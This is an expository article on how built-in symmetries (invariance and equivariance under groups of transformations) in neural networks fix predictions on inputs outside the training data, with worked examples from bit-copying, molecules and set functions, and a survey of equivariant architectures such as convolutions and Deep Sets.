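# Built-in symmetries in neural networks and how they determine extrapolation

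## What are a symmetry and an orbit, and why do training data leave unseen inputs undecided?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers collect examples, each an input paired with the correct output (its label), and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the labels. The aim is to get good answers on inputs that nobody has labelled yet, and a well-trained network usually gives them when those inputs are of the same kind as the examples. On other kinds of input, the network extrapolates, and the examples don't determine its answer.

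Symmetry is one way to settle what a network does on inputs it has never seen. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when shifted ten pixels to the left, and a molecule keeps its energy when rotated. A network has a built-in symmetry if its design makes its output obey such a rule whatever its weights. The best-known example is the convolutional network, whose layers treat every position in an image alike. The network's output on one photograph then determines its output on every shifted copy, including copies unlike anything in the training set. Whether this helps depends on whether the rule holds for the task.

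### Groups, actions and orbits

Shifting a photograph ten pixels left and then five pixels up amounts to a single shift, which another shift can undo. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone in this way. The survey *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) lists the formal conditions: combining two members gives a member of the same set; the placement of brackets in a chain of combinations doesn't affect the result; one member, the identity, does nothing; and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The order of the transformations may matter. For example, rotating a book about two different axes usually leaves it in a different orientation if the rotations are swapped.

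Six transformations map an equilateral triangle onto itself: rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three reflections. Each rearranges the three corners in a different way, and three corners have exactly six arrangements. So the symmetries of the triangle and the reorderings of a three-item list are the same group, in the sense that they combine and undo in the same way.

Since the same group can appear in such different places, a further rule, called a group action, specifies what its members do to a particular kind of object. A rotation acts on a molecule by turning the position of every atom about a common centre. A reordering acts on a list by moving its entries. A shift acts on a photograph by moving the colours across the grid. If x(u) is the colour at position u, the shifted photograph has at u the colour that was originally at g⁻¹u, so (g·x)(u) = x(g⁻¹u), as long as nothing moves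 past the edge of the frame. An action must also respect combination, meaning that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying gh.

The orbit of an input x is everything that the group can turn it into:

orbit(x) = { g·x : g in the group }

*Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) illustrates an orbit with a handwritten digit 4, whose orbit under rotation is the same 4 at every possible angle. A molecule's orbit under rotation contains all its orientations, and the orbit of the list (A, B, C) under reordering contains its six possible orderings. If g turns x into y, then g⁻¹ turns y back into x, so any input reachable from one is reachable from the other. A group therefore divides the space of inputs into orbits, with every input in exactly one.

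### Invariance and equivariance

Take the task of naming the object in a photograph, and let f be the function that gives the right name. Shifting the picture should not change the name. A function with this property is invariant:

f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group

Moving a whole molecule, rotating it, or exchanging identical atoms also leaves its energy unchanged (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*).

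Forces on the atoms need another definition. Picture two atoms on a horizontal line, stretched too far apart, so that each pulls on the other. The force on the left atom points right. Now turn the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise. The left atom is at the bottom, and the force on it has to point up, towards its partner. An invariant function would go on giving a force to the right, at a right angle to the bond, which is simply wrong. The force must turn with the molecule. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, write the two requirements side by side, with R for the positions of all the atoms and Q for a rotation:

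E(QR) = E(R) for the energy, F(QR) = Q F(R) for the forces

The second is an instance of equivariance, in which the output changes in a fixed way that matches the change in the input:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the right-hand side g acts on outputs, and that action can differ from the action on inputs. A program that marks which pixels of a photograph belong to the cat is equivariant under shifts, because the mask has to move along with the picture. Invariance is the special case in which the group acts on outputs by doing nothing, as *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) puts it. (Textbooks on signal processing often write "shift-invariant" where the word here would be "equivariant".)

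For atoms, the second formula follows from the first. The force on an atom measures how fast the energy falls as the atom moves. If an atom moves by a small step d in the original molecule and by the rotated step Qd in the rotated one, the two molecules are still rotated copies of each other, so the energy changes by the same amount in both. The component of F(QR) along Qd therefore equals the component of F(R) along d. Since this holds for every step d, F(QR) must equal Q F(R). *Scalar-pathway fidelity improves physical accuracy in short-range equivariant interatomic potentials* (2026) uses the same derivation for a working model, with reflections included. A single output can also be invariant under one group and equivariant under another. Forces stay the same when the whole molecule is shifted, rotate when it is rotated, and are reordered when identical atoms are renumbered.

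Whether a transformation counts as a symmetry depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* gives the example of tissue slides, which can be placed under the microscope with either side up, so a mirror image is as good as the original, whereas mirroring a road sign may change its meaning. Rotating a handwritten digit by a few degrees doesn't change its value, but a half turn makes a 6 into a 9.

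### What the data leave open

The support of a training distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. Being outside the support is a stronger condition than being absent from the training set. If a collection process yields only upright photographs, an upright photograph that nobody happened to collect is still inside the support, and a larger collection might have included it. But an upside-down photograph is outside the support, so collecting more data with the same process will never produce one.

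Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, reduce the problem to a case with two symbols. The training data contain unlimited examples of the sequence (A, B), all labeled C, and none of the sequence (B, A). The natural way to choose a label for (B, A) is to use the probability of C given (B, A), which is the probability of seeing (B, A) with label C divided by the probability of seeing (B, A) at all. Both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. More examples of (A, B) don't change this, and neither does a prior belief about which sequences are common.

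Two different tasks could have produced these data. In one, C means that A and B are both present, so (B, A) should also get C. In the other, C means that A came first, so (B, A) should get something else. Models of the two tasks agree on every training example. They also agree on every held-out example, because engineers normally make a validation set by setting aside part of the same data, which contains only (A, B). Under reordering, (A, B) and (B, A) form one orbit, with one member in the training data and one outside the support. We call such an orbit partly seen, and an orbit with no member in the training data unseen.

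Training data also leave unseen inputs undecided whenever the class of functions is flexible enough. McCormick (2026) gives a short proof in *Position*. Take any function f that fits the data and a small ball of inputs that does not touch the support. Add to f a smooth bump that is zero outside the ball and nonzero at its centre. The new function equals f on the whole support but differs from it inside the ball, by as much as one likes, because the bump can have any height. McCormick states the result for data that lie on a thin surface within a larger space, as data with many measured features tend to, but the argument only requires that the ball miss the support and that the class of functions contain the changed f. He notes that large neural networks can approximate such local changes.

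Real labels are noisy, and two candidate functions may agree only roughly on the support, which makes the question less clear-cut. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, work out how much data it then takes to separate them. Suppose the candidates differ on the training window by a typical amount ε, the labels carry random noise of typical size σ, and there are n examples. Any procedure that looks at the examples and picks one candidate will, for at least one of the two, be right with probability no higher than

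Φ( √n · ε / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. If ε is a hundredth of σ, then 100 examples give a limit of about 52 per cent, while a million examples push the limit almost to 100. So more data can expose a small difference on the support. If the difference there is exactly zero, the limit is one half for every n, which is a coin flip. The result covers training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation (repeated training with a different part of the data held out each time) alike. McCormick proves a matching statement about scientific mechanisms: if two of them generate the same observations, further observations from the same source never help to decide between them.

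Aguilar and colleagues also show the effect in a trained network. They fitted the curve sin x on the interval from −π to π, where a certain polynomial of degree nine stays within about one per cent of it; past π the sine keeps oscillating and the polynomial shoots off. A network that received x itself had an error of 0.3 per cent on the training interval and 155.9 per cent between π and 3π. A network of the same design that received the pair (sin x, cos x) in place of x had the same 0.3 per cent error on the training interval, and 0.3 per cent outside it too. That pair of numbers repeats each time x grows by 2π, so the second network has a built-in symmetry under shifts by 2π, and it did well because the target has this symmetry as well. Had the polynomial been the truth, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8 per cent. (There was no noise in this test, so in principle the data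 could have separated the sine from the polynomial. The network that received x ended up far from both.)

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reported the same problem in practical systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where predictors with equally strong held-out scores behaved very differently in deployment.

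### Every learner fills the gap with an assumption

A trained network gives some output on (B, A) whether or not one has been defined, so something other than the data must determine that output. A counting argument shows that this is unavoidable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell). There are eight kinds of bowl, and after six have been tasted, four ways of labelling the other two remain. Any guess about those two is fully right under one labelling, half right under two, and fully wrong under one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) generalizes this count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the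 data, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign each label to any given unseen input.

Such counts show that any method that makes predictions from data alone contains an assumption, usually called its inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods instead take the assumption openly as a second input, a set of functions to search through. Some researchers have concluded from the same counts that all learning methods are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly disagree, because that conclusion follows only if every conceivable labelling gets the same weight, which amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible.

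Ebtekar and colleagues take a function on the numbers 0 to 18 with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and ask for f(0). Most people will answer 0, because f(x) = x fits. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 19, and it gives f(0) = 9. People may share a preference for the simpler function, but that preference is hard to define. The length of a function's description depends on the language used to write it, and any preference can be turned into a preference for short descriptions by choosing a suitable language.

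*Engression* (2023) measures how much a precise assumption leaves undecided as the largest disagreement, outside the support, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree on the support. For straight-line functions the disagreement is zero, so the data determine the function everywhere. If the assumption is only that the slope's magnitude never exceeds L, two functions can differ by up to 2Lδ at a distance δ from the support. If it is only that the function never decreases, the disagreement has no limit, since one function can stay flat past the last data point while another jumps by any amount.

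A symmetry is a precise assumption that f(g·x) = f(x), or the equivariant version, holds for every g in a stated group. In Mouli and Ribeiro's example, the group has two members, "leave the order alone" and "swap", and the equation gives f(B, A) = f(A, B) = C. People seem to make a similar inference without being taught to. Mouli and Ribeiro cite experiments from 1982 in which young children who had learned to respond with F when shown D assumed that D was the right response to F, while monkeys and baboons did not. Their learning method starts from known symmetries and gives one up only when the training data contradict it. Examples of (A, B) alone cannot contradict the swap rule, because they fit it and its opposite equally well, so anyone who adopts the rule has to get it from somewhere else.

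## How does assuming a symmetry fix predictions on inputs never seen?

In the two-symbol example, if the assumed symmetry holds for the task, the label of (A, B) determines the label of (B, A). The same reasoning applies to any symmetry group, to outputs that change along with the input, and to any number of labelled inputs.

### From one input to its whole orbit

Call the true function t and the model f. Assume that both are equivariant under a group G and that they agree on a set S of inputs. Let y be any input in an orbit that S touches. Then S contains some x with y = g·x, and

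f(y) = f(g·x) = g·f(x) = g·t(x) = t(g·x) = t(y)

The first and last steps only rewrite y as g·x. In between, the model's equivariance gives f(g·x) = g·f(x), agreement on S lets us replace f(x) with t(x), and the equivariance of the true function gives g·t(x) = t(g·x). So f and t agree on every orbit that contains a point of S. The proof holds however far y lies from x, even if the training distribution could never produce y. If the true function lacks the assumed symmetry, the step g·t(x) = t(g·x) can fail, but the model still outputs g·f(x) at y.

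One label fixes the prediction for every input in the same orbit. For a finite group, the size of the orbit is the number of transformations divided by the number that leave the input unchanged (its stabilizer). This is the orbit-stabilizer theorem, which *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (2023) reviews in a form that also covers infinite groups. A list of four entries can be reordered in 24 ways, so a label for (A, B, C, D) fixes the predictions for 24 lists. The list (A, A, B, B) has four reorderings in its stabilizer (do nothing, swap the As, swap the Bs, or swap both pairs), so its label fixes the predictions for only six.

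### The error carries over unchanged

A trained network seldom matches the truth exactly, even on its training inputs. Suppose that it misses at x by the error f(x) − t(x), and that each transformation acts on outputs linearly, as rotations and reorderings do. Then

f(g·x) − t(g·x) = g·f(x) − g·t(x) = g·(f(x) − t(x))

The error at the transformed input is the transformed error. Rotations, reflections and reorderings don't change the length of a vector, so

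|f(g·x) − t(g·x)| = |f(x) − t(x)|

The same holds for the average error over a test set, which doesn't change if every molecule in the set is rotated by the same g. The condition on lengths matters. Doubling every length in a floor plan quadruples its area, so the error of a model that respects this rule also quadruples in square metres, though it stays the same as a percentage of the area.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves this for a world model, a network that predicts what an environment will do next. One part of the network, the encoder, turns an observation into a list of numbers, and another part predicts how those numbers will change. Wang divides the squared error by the squared size of the true change, so a model that predicts no change scores 1. Rotation changes neither quantity, so the ratio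 is the same at every orientation. The proof does not depend on the weights, so an untrained network with random weights also has the same error at every orientation, even though its predictions are useless.

In one of Wang's three-dimensional tasks, the trained model scored about 0.43 on the orientations in its training data, a moderate fit, and the theorem implies that it gets the same score on all other orientations. Errors learned in training also extend to unseen inputs. If a shift-invariant network has learned to classify a mislabelled picture of a 4 as a 9, it classifies every shifted copy of that picture as a 9.

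For the same reason, a constant error across orientations is weak evidence of anything new about the model. Wang treats this measurement as a check that the code implements the symmetry. The informative measurement is the error on held-out examples at one orientation, because it also holds for all rotated copies of those examples.

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) extends the result to predictions many steps ahead, provided the environment itself obeys the symmetry. It also shows that checking a few transformations is enough to cover every transformation composed from them. If f respects g and h separately, then f(gh·x) = g·f(h·x) = gh·f(x). Six checks therefore cover all 64 combinations of six independent symmetries that are each either applied or not.

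The same paper proves a converse, that a model f must be equivariant if its error is constant along orbits for every equivariant true function. If only the identity leaves an input x unchanged, some equivariant true function equals f(x) at x, and therefore g·f(x) at g·x. The model's error against that function is zero at x, so it must also be zero at g·x, which means f(g·x) = g·f(x). A network without the symmetry may still have constant error along orbits on one task, but this isn't guaranteed on the next.

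### What a symmetric input allows

If a transformation g leaves an input x unchanged, an equivariant function f must satisfy f(x) = f(g·x) = g·f(x), so g must also leave the output unchanged. *SymmPI* (Dobriban and Yu, 2023), a work on prediction with symmetric data, states this as a requirement that the input's stabilizer, the set of transformations that leave it unchanged, lie inside the output's stabilizer.

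In carbon dioxide, the symmetry constraint alone gives the correct force on the carbon atom. The three atoms lie on a line, with the carbon midway between the two oxygens. Any rotation about the line leaves the molecule unchanged, so the force on the carbon can't point sideways. A half turn about an axis through the carbon, perpendicular to the line, only swaps the oxygens, so the force can't point along the line either and must be zero.

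In other tasks, the constraint rules out the desired output. For example, an equivariant function cannot mark exactly one of the largest entries in (5, 5, 2). Swapping the two fives leaves the list unchanged, so it must also leave the marks unchanged, which means the function marks both fives or neither. Choosing just one requires a tie-breaker that breaks the symmetry.

Within an orbit, the only restriction on an equivariant function f is that its output at an input r must be unchanged by the stabilizer of r. We can pick one member r of the orbit, choose any output v that meets this condition, and define f(g·r) = g·v. Two transformations g and h that take r to the same input also give the same output, because if g·r = h·r, then h⁻¹g is in the stabilizer of r, so it leaves v unchanged and g·v = h·v. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) uses a construction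 of this kind to make the phrase "without loss of generality" precise: if we treat one canonical case per orbit and check the stabilizer condition, the other cases follow. An equivariant function therefore consists of one independent choice per orbit.

### Copying a four-bit number

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small neural networks to copy strings of ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 strings learned to do it, but one trained only on the strings ending in 0 (the even numbers) did not copy the odd ones. Given ten 1s, for instance, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number and size of the hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference. When Marcus informally showed people a five-digit version, they consistently copied the whole string.

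He considered the network's final 0 a reasonable induction, since the last output digit was never 1 in the training data. He traced it to the training procedure, backpropagation, which changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The last input digit was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. The weights leading into each output digit also change independently of the other outputs, so learning to copy the first digit did not help the network copy the last. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) later proved that a broad class of learning algorithms fails in a similar way, though some ways of encoding the inputs allow partial success.

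Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, gives a four-digit version of the puzzle. The training data pair each of the eight even binary numbers from 0000 to 1110 with itself. Each of the eight odd numbers could have any of 16 outputs, so 16⁸ = 2³² (about 4.3 billion) functions fit the data.

Now assume that the function is equivariant to reordering the digits: rearranging the input digits rearranges the output digits in the same way. Reordering never changes how many 1s a number contains, and it can turn any number into any other with the same count, so there are five orbits, one for each possible count of 1s.

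| Number of 1s | Members in the training data | Members outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | none |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010 | 0001 |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 0110 | 1001, 0101, 0011 |
| 3 | 1110 | 1101, 1011, 0111 |
| 4 | none | 1111 |

The output for 0111 follows from that for 1110, which maps to 1110 in the data. Swapping the first and last digits turns both the input and the output into 0111. The same reasoning gives the outputs for seven of the eight odd numbers, and each output is a copy of its input.

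That leaves 1111, which is alone in its orbit because every reordering of its digits leaves it unchanged. Its output must also stay the same under every reordering, so it can only be 0000 or 1111. Marcus's networks, shrunk to this size, would output 1110, which the symmetry forbids. Only two of the four billion functions remain: plain copying, and a function that copies every digit unless all of them are 1, in which case it returns 0000. The second function fits all the data and respects the symmetry, though it looks contrived.

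Four of the 24 reorderings are enough to settle the same seven numbers and leave the same two options for 1111. These four move every digit along by the same number of places, with digits that drop off one end returning at the other. A smaller group, which only swaps the last two digits, settles just 0001, 0101, 1001 and 1101. The other four odd numbers end in 11, so the swap doesn't change them and only requires the last two digits of their outputs to match each other. Each has eight possible outputs, so 8⁴ = 4,096 functions still fit.

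This also assumes a pairing between input and output positions, because a reordering has to act on both. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) notes that inputs and outputs are distinct spaces even when they have the same size, and that there need not be one unambiguous identity function between them.

### Architectures assume more than their symmetry

If a network applies the same rule to each digit separately, the training data also determine its output for 1111. Only four rules turn a single digit into a single digit: copy it, flip it, always return 0, or always return 1. The training pair 1000 → 1000 eliminates all but copying, so the output for 1111 must be 1111. This network is equivariant to reordering, but so is one in which each output digit also depends on how many 1s the whole string contains, and that network can represent the rival function.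 The first network cannot, because each of its output digits may depend only on the input digit in the same position.

Marcus considered a design in which a single copying unit moves along the string. He agreed that it would extend copying to any string, but regarded it as an implementation of a symbolic program ("for each bit, copy it"), not an alternative to one. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes people as making much the same assumption, since it seems obvious to them that the rightmost digit should be treated like the others.

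Linearity is another assumption that, combined with a symmetry, can determine the remaining predictions. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on the five-digit task. A linear network failed on the odd numbers, with a mean squared error of 0.99, while a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weighted sum at every position, had an error of 0.00003. The four-digit version shows why the combination works. A linear function's output for 1111 is the sum of its outputs for 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. The data determine the first three of these, but linearity alone doesn't determine the output for 0001. The symmetry does, but without linearity it doesn't determine the output for 1111. Given the data, the two assumptions together determine every output.

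Mitchell and colleagues also solved the task without any symmetry between positions. One network read the string as a single number and fitted a straight line through the origin. Another was the failed linear network with the digit 0 encoded as the number 1 and the digit 1 as the number 0, so that the last input was active in every training example. These networks and the convolutional network all copy odd numbers almost perfectly, so other tasks are needed to distinguish between their assumptions. The convolutional network also handles longer strings and multiplication by powers of two, which shifts the digits, whereas the switch of encoding fails when more than one digit is constant in the training data.

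### Orbits that the data never touch

An equivariant function can be chosen independently on each orbit, so data from one orbit don't constrain its values on another. At any single input on an unseen orbit, the symmetry restricts the output only through the stabilizer condition.

A water molecule has three atoms and so nine coordinates. Shifts account for three of these and rotations for another three, which leaves three to describe the molecule's shape, for instance as the distances between the atoms. Aspirin has 21 atoms and so 63 coordinates, but the symmetry still removes only six. The predictions of a symmetric model trained on relaxed molecules carry over to every rotated copy of them, but a molecule with a strongly stretched bond belongs to a new orbit, where the symmetry does not fix the prediction.

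Changes such as dimmer light or a different camera also lie outside a group of shifts and rotations. The guarantee still covers any shift or rotation that accompanies them. If the true label depends on neither lighting nor position, the model makes the same error on a dim photograph as on a copy shifted to the left, but that error may be large. Interactions between objects can shrink the group too. When several objects move without touching, the dynamics stay the same if each object is shifted or rotated separately. Once they push each other, only shifting or rotating the whole scene together is a symmetry, and Wang notes that the guarantee then covers only that smaller group. The model has to learn the effects of how the objects are arranged relative to one another.

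*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different assumption for inputs that no known symmetry relates to the training data. The method rewrites a new input x as a training input x′, called the anchor, plus a difference Δ = x − x′. It chooses the anchor so that some pair of training inputs differs by about Δ. The anchor and a difference close to Δ have then both appeared in training, and only their combination is new. The method is called transductive because it predicts by comparing the new input with particular training examples.

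Suppose a function has the values 3, 6 and 12 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and we want its value at 3. We can write 3 as the anchor 2 plus the difference 1, and make a table with a row for each difference and a column for each anchor, where each cell holds the function's value at their sum. Cell (1, 2), for difference 1 and anchor 2, is empty. If every cell is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, the missing value is cell (1, 0) times cell (0, 2), divided by cell (0, 0), which is 6 × 12 / 3 = 24. The function 3·2ˣ satisfies this assumption and equals 24 at x = 3. A sine needs a sum of two such products, because sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ for anchor x′ and difference Δ.

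Netanyahu and colleagues use neural networks to turn the difference and the anchor into two lists of p numbers, and predict the sum of the p products. They prove a bound on the squared error under three conditions:

- The training pairs cover the whole table except for one block of combinations.
- The true function really is a sum of p such products.
- The covered part varies enough to determine them.

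If the training error is small enough, the test error is at most

training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

Here κ measures how thinly the training pairs cover the table, M is the largest size of the true output, and σ measures how much the covered part varies. With κ = 1 and M = σ, the worst-case factor is 65, compared with exactly 1 for a length-preserving symmetry. In return for the larger factor, the networks learn from pairs of training inputs what a difference does to the output, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

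The method can't extrapolate far beyond the data because the differences it uses must be similar to ones seen in training, so with training inputs between 0 and 2 it can't predict for inputs much above 4. The three values also can't confirm its assumption, because 3·2ˣ + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits them too but gives 30 at 3.

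## How is a symmetry built into a neural network, and what makes it inexact?

The guarantee about unseen inputs applies to a network only if f(g·x) = g·f(x) holds whatever values training gives to the weights. Most designs achieve this one layer at a time. A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another, and a chain of equivariant layers is equivariant. For two layers,

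f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x))

If the last step is invariant, such as a sum over all positions, the whole network is invariant. Other designs leave the layers unchanged and modify the inputs or outputs instead.

### Convolution

In a fully connected layer, each output is a separate weighted sum of all the inputs, which then passes through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (it replaces negative numbers with zero). Four inputs and four outputs need 16 weights, and a pattern at the left end of the input meets different weights from the same pattern at the right end. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, called a filter, along the input. If x(v) is the input at position v and w is the filter, the output at position u is

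y(u) = Σᵥ x(v) w(v − u)

In a convolutional layer, the weight between input position v and output position u depends only on their offset, v − u. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show why this makes the layer equivariant under shifts. Shifting the input by t replaces x(v) with x(v − t), so the new output at u is Σᵥ x(v − t) w(v − u). Writing v′ for v − t turns this into Σᵥ′ x(v′) w(v′ − (u − t)). This is the old output at u − t, so the output has also shifted by t. Applying ReLU or adding the same constant at every position preserves equivariance because neither operation depends on position.

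On a ring of four positions, where the filter wraps around, a convolutional layer has 4 free weights instead of the 16 in a general linear layer. The layer can't treat positions differently, so no stack of such layers can classify a bright dot as being on the left or the right. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) cites a theorem that a linear map is equivariant if and only if it is a convolution over the group in question, so convolution excludes no equivariant linear map.

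### Quarter turns

A filter that responds to vertical edges in a photograph stops responding to them when the photograph is turned on its side. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a turned image with a filter gives exactly the same result as convolving the original image with the filter turned back, and then turning the output. A layer that also contains the turned filter therefore still has the right responses. Their group convolution applies every filter in all four orientations and keeps the four output maps. A quarter turn of the image then turns each map and moves it to the next of the four slots, with the last moving to the first.

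Later layers have to respect this motion as well, so their filters also have four slots. The output is

y(g) = Σₕ x(h) w(g⁻¹h)

where g and h run over every combination of a shift and a quarter turn. The weight depends only on the transformation that leads from g to h, just as it depended only on an offset before, and the same renaming inside the sum proves equivariance. At the end, the network can take the largest or the average value over the four slots. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses such a step to get a label that ignores the orientation of a tissue slide, or a mask that turns with it.

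*Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) describes how the maps and the filters both gain an extra dimension of length 4, or 8 with reflections. A group layer with the same total number of maps as an ordinary layer does the same number of multiplications with a quarter of the weights. Replacing each ordinary map with a set of four increases the multiplications sixteenfold.

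Discarding orientation right after the first layer would save computation but lose too much information. If each of the four strokes of a square is turned 90 degrees about its own midpoint, the strokes meet at the centre and form a cross. A layer that records the position of each stroke but not its orientation gives the same output for both figures. Cohen and Welling point out more generally that invariant features can't show whether parts are in the right spatial arrangement, and *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which early invariance lowered performance.

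A network whose final output is invariant to rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. King and colleagues note that such invariance also discards useful information about tropical cyclones, because a storm's motion makes its orientation informative about whether it will intensify. Their networks pool only over small rotations, so their invariance is only approximate.

### Sets

For reordering, the constraint on a layer is even tighter. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, prove that a standard layer with one number per entry is equivariant under all reorderings exactly when it has the form

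yᵢ = σ( λxᵢ + γ Σⱼ xⱼ )

where σ is the nonlinear function. Some reordering carries any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the weights between different positions must be equal, and the weights from each position to itself must be equal for a similar reason. Four entries leave 2 free weights out of 16. In the four-digit copying puzzle, this is a layer whose output at each place depends on the digit there and on the number of 1s in the string.

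An invariant function of a set can take the form ρ(Σ φ(x)), where one network φ processes each element separately, the results are summed, and a second network ρ processes the total. Zaheer and colleagues prove that every order-independent function has this form if the elements come from a countable collection, such as words or whole numbers. To see why, let φ(A) = 1, φ(B) = 10 and φ(C) = 100. The list (A, A, C) has the total 102, whose digits count the copies of each letter. This works as long as no list has more than nine entries. The total contains everything about the list except its order, so ρ can assign any output to it. For elements that are real numbers, the proof covers only sets of a fixed size.

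The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of elements. But the theorem doesn't imply that ρ is easy to learn. In the example, ρ may have to give unrelated outputs for 102 and 111. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) therefore separately defines the case in which φ and ρ are both continuous. According to the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), the form can approximate any continuous order-independent function of a fixed number of vectors arbitrarily closely.

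### Distances, vectors and tensors

Rotations in three dimensions form an infinite group, so a network can't keep one feature map per orientation. One solution is to give it only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. If Q is a rotation, then (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b for any two vectors a and b, so inner products don't change, and neither do the distances between atoms. Any network that takes only these as inputs is invariant to rotation.

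Reflections preserve distances too, so a network given only distances produces the same output for a molecule and its mirror image. That is wrong for a property such as the direction in which a substance turns polarised light. The number of distances also grows quickly with the number of atoms. Aspirin's 21 atoms have 210 distances between them, though 57 numbers are enough to describe the molecule's shape.

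The network should also ignore how the atoms are numbered, and combining the two symmetries carelessly loses information. Four identical atoms at (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a kite. Moving the last atom to (3, 1) makes a trapezoid. Both shapes have the distances 4, 2, √2, √2, √10 and √10, so a network that applies a function to each distance and sums the results can't distinguish them. To do so, it has to record which distances share an atom.

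A force must turn with the molecule, so invariant features can't represent it directly. A network can compute an energy and take forces from its slope, or it can carry vectors through its layers alongside scalars (plain numbers). If it carries vectors, rotating a layer's input must rotate its output vectors in the same way, which rules out some common operations. For example, applying ReLU to each coordinate of (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which a quarter turn anticlockwise takes to (0, 1). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the two results differ. Adding vectors, multiplying them by scalars and taking their inner products all respect rotation, so equivariant layers use these operations.

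Suppose a layer describes an atom by summing contributions from its neighbours, each of which supplies a scalar that depends on its distance and a vector that points towards it. Four neighbours at distance 1 could form a flat square or a tetrahedron around the atom. In both cases the scalars have the same total and the vectors cancel, so the layer's description is identical. A tensor feature can distinguish the two. For each neighbour, we multiply every pair of its coordinates and put the nine products in a 3 × 3 array, which, like a vector, changes in a fixed way under rotation. The diagonal of the summed array is (2, 2, 0) for a square in the horizontal plane and (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) for the tetrahedron. Some other arrangements have the same summed 3 × 3 array, and distinguishing them requires arrays with more indices. Each extra index triples the number of entries.

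### Averaging over the orbit

Orbit averaging works with any network f, whatever its layers. It runs f on every transformed copy of the input and averages the outputs:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), summed over all g in G

where |G| is the number of transformations. Replacing x with h·x only changes the order in which the sum goes through the copies, so f̄ is invariant. For an equivariant result, each term becomes g⁻¹·f(g·x), which undoes the transformation before averaging.

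Averaging the function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ over the group that swaps its two inputs changes its weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2). On the swapped input, f gives 3x₂ + x₁, so the average of the two outputs is (4x₁ + 4x₂)/2 = 2x₁ + 2x₂. For the input (5, 2), the two outputs are 17 and 11, and their average is 14, which the new weights also give.

The weights (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). Averaging keeps the first part and removes the second, since x₁ − x₂ changes sign under the swap. Averaging again changes nothing. Mouli and Ribeiro use this operation, known as the Reynolds operator, to build layers. They prove that a linear neuron is invariant exactly when averaging leaves its weights unchanged, so a designer can restrict the weights in advance and avoid running the network on each transformed input. With nonlinear functions, averaging the weights can give a different result from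 averaging the outputs. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂), averaging the weights gives zero, but averaging the outputs gives the symmetric function |x₁ − x₂|/2.

Output averaging doesn't change a function that is already symmetric, so if the original networks can approximate every continuous function, their averages can approximate every symmetric one. Designs that constrain each layer need a separate proof that they can do the same. King and colleagues cite such proofs for several classes, along with known limitations of shallow equivariant networks.

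Averaging the network's output over every transformation can take too many runs. Quarter turns need only 4, but the reorderings of a ten-entry list need 3,628,800. Averaging over a random sample takes fewer runs but makes the result only roughly symmetric. An exact method that also takes fewer runs is to average over a few transformations chosen to suit the input x, called a frame, F(x). When the input is transformed by g, the frame must change with it, so that F(g·x) consists of the transformations gh for h in F(x). The network runs on h⁻¹·x for each h in F(x). For the input g·x, it runs on (gh)⁻¹·(g·x) = h⁻¹·x, the same inputs as before, so the average is the same.

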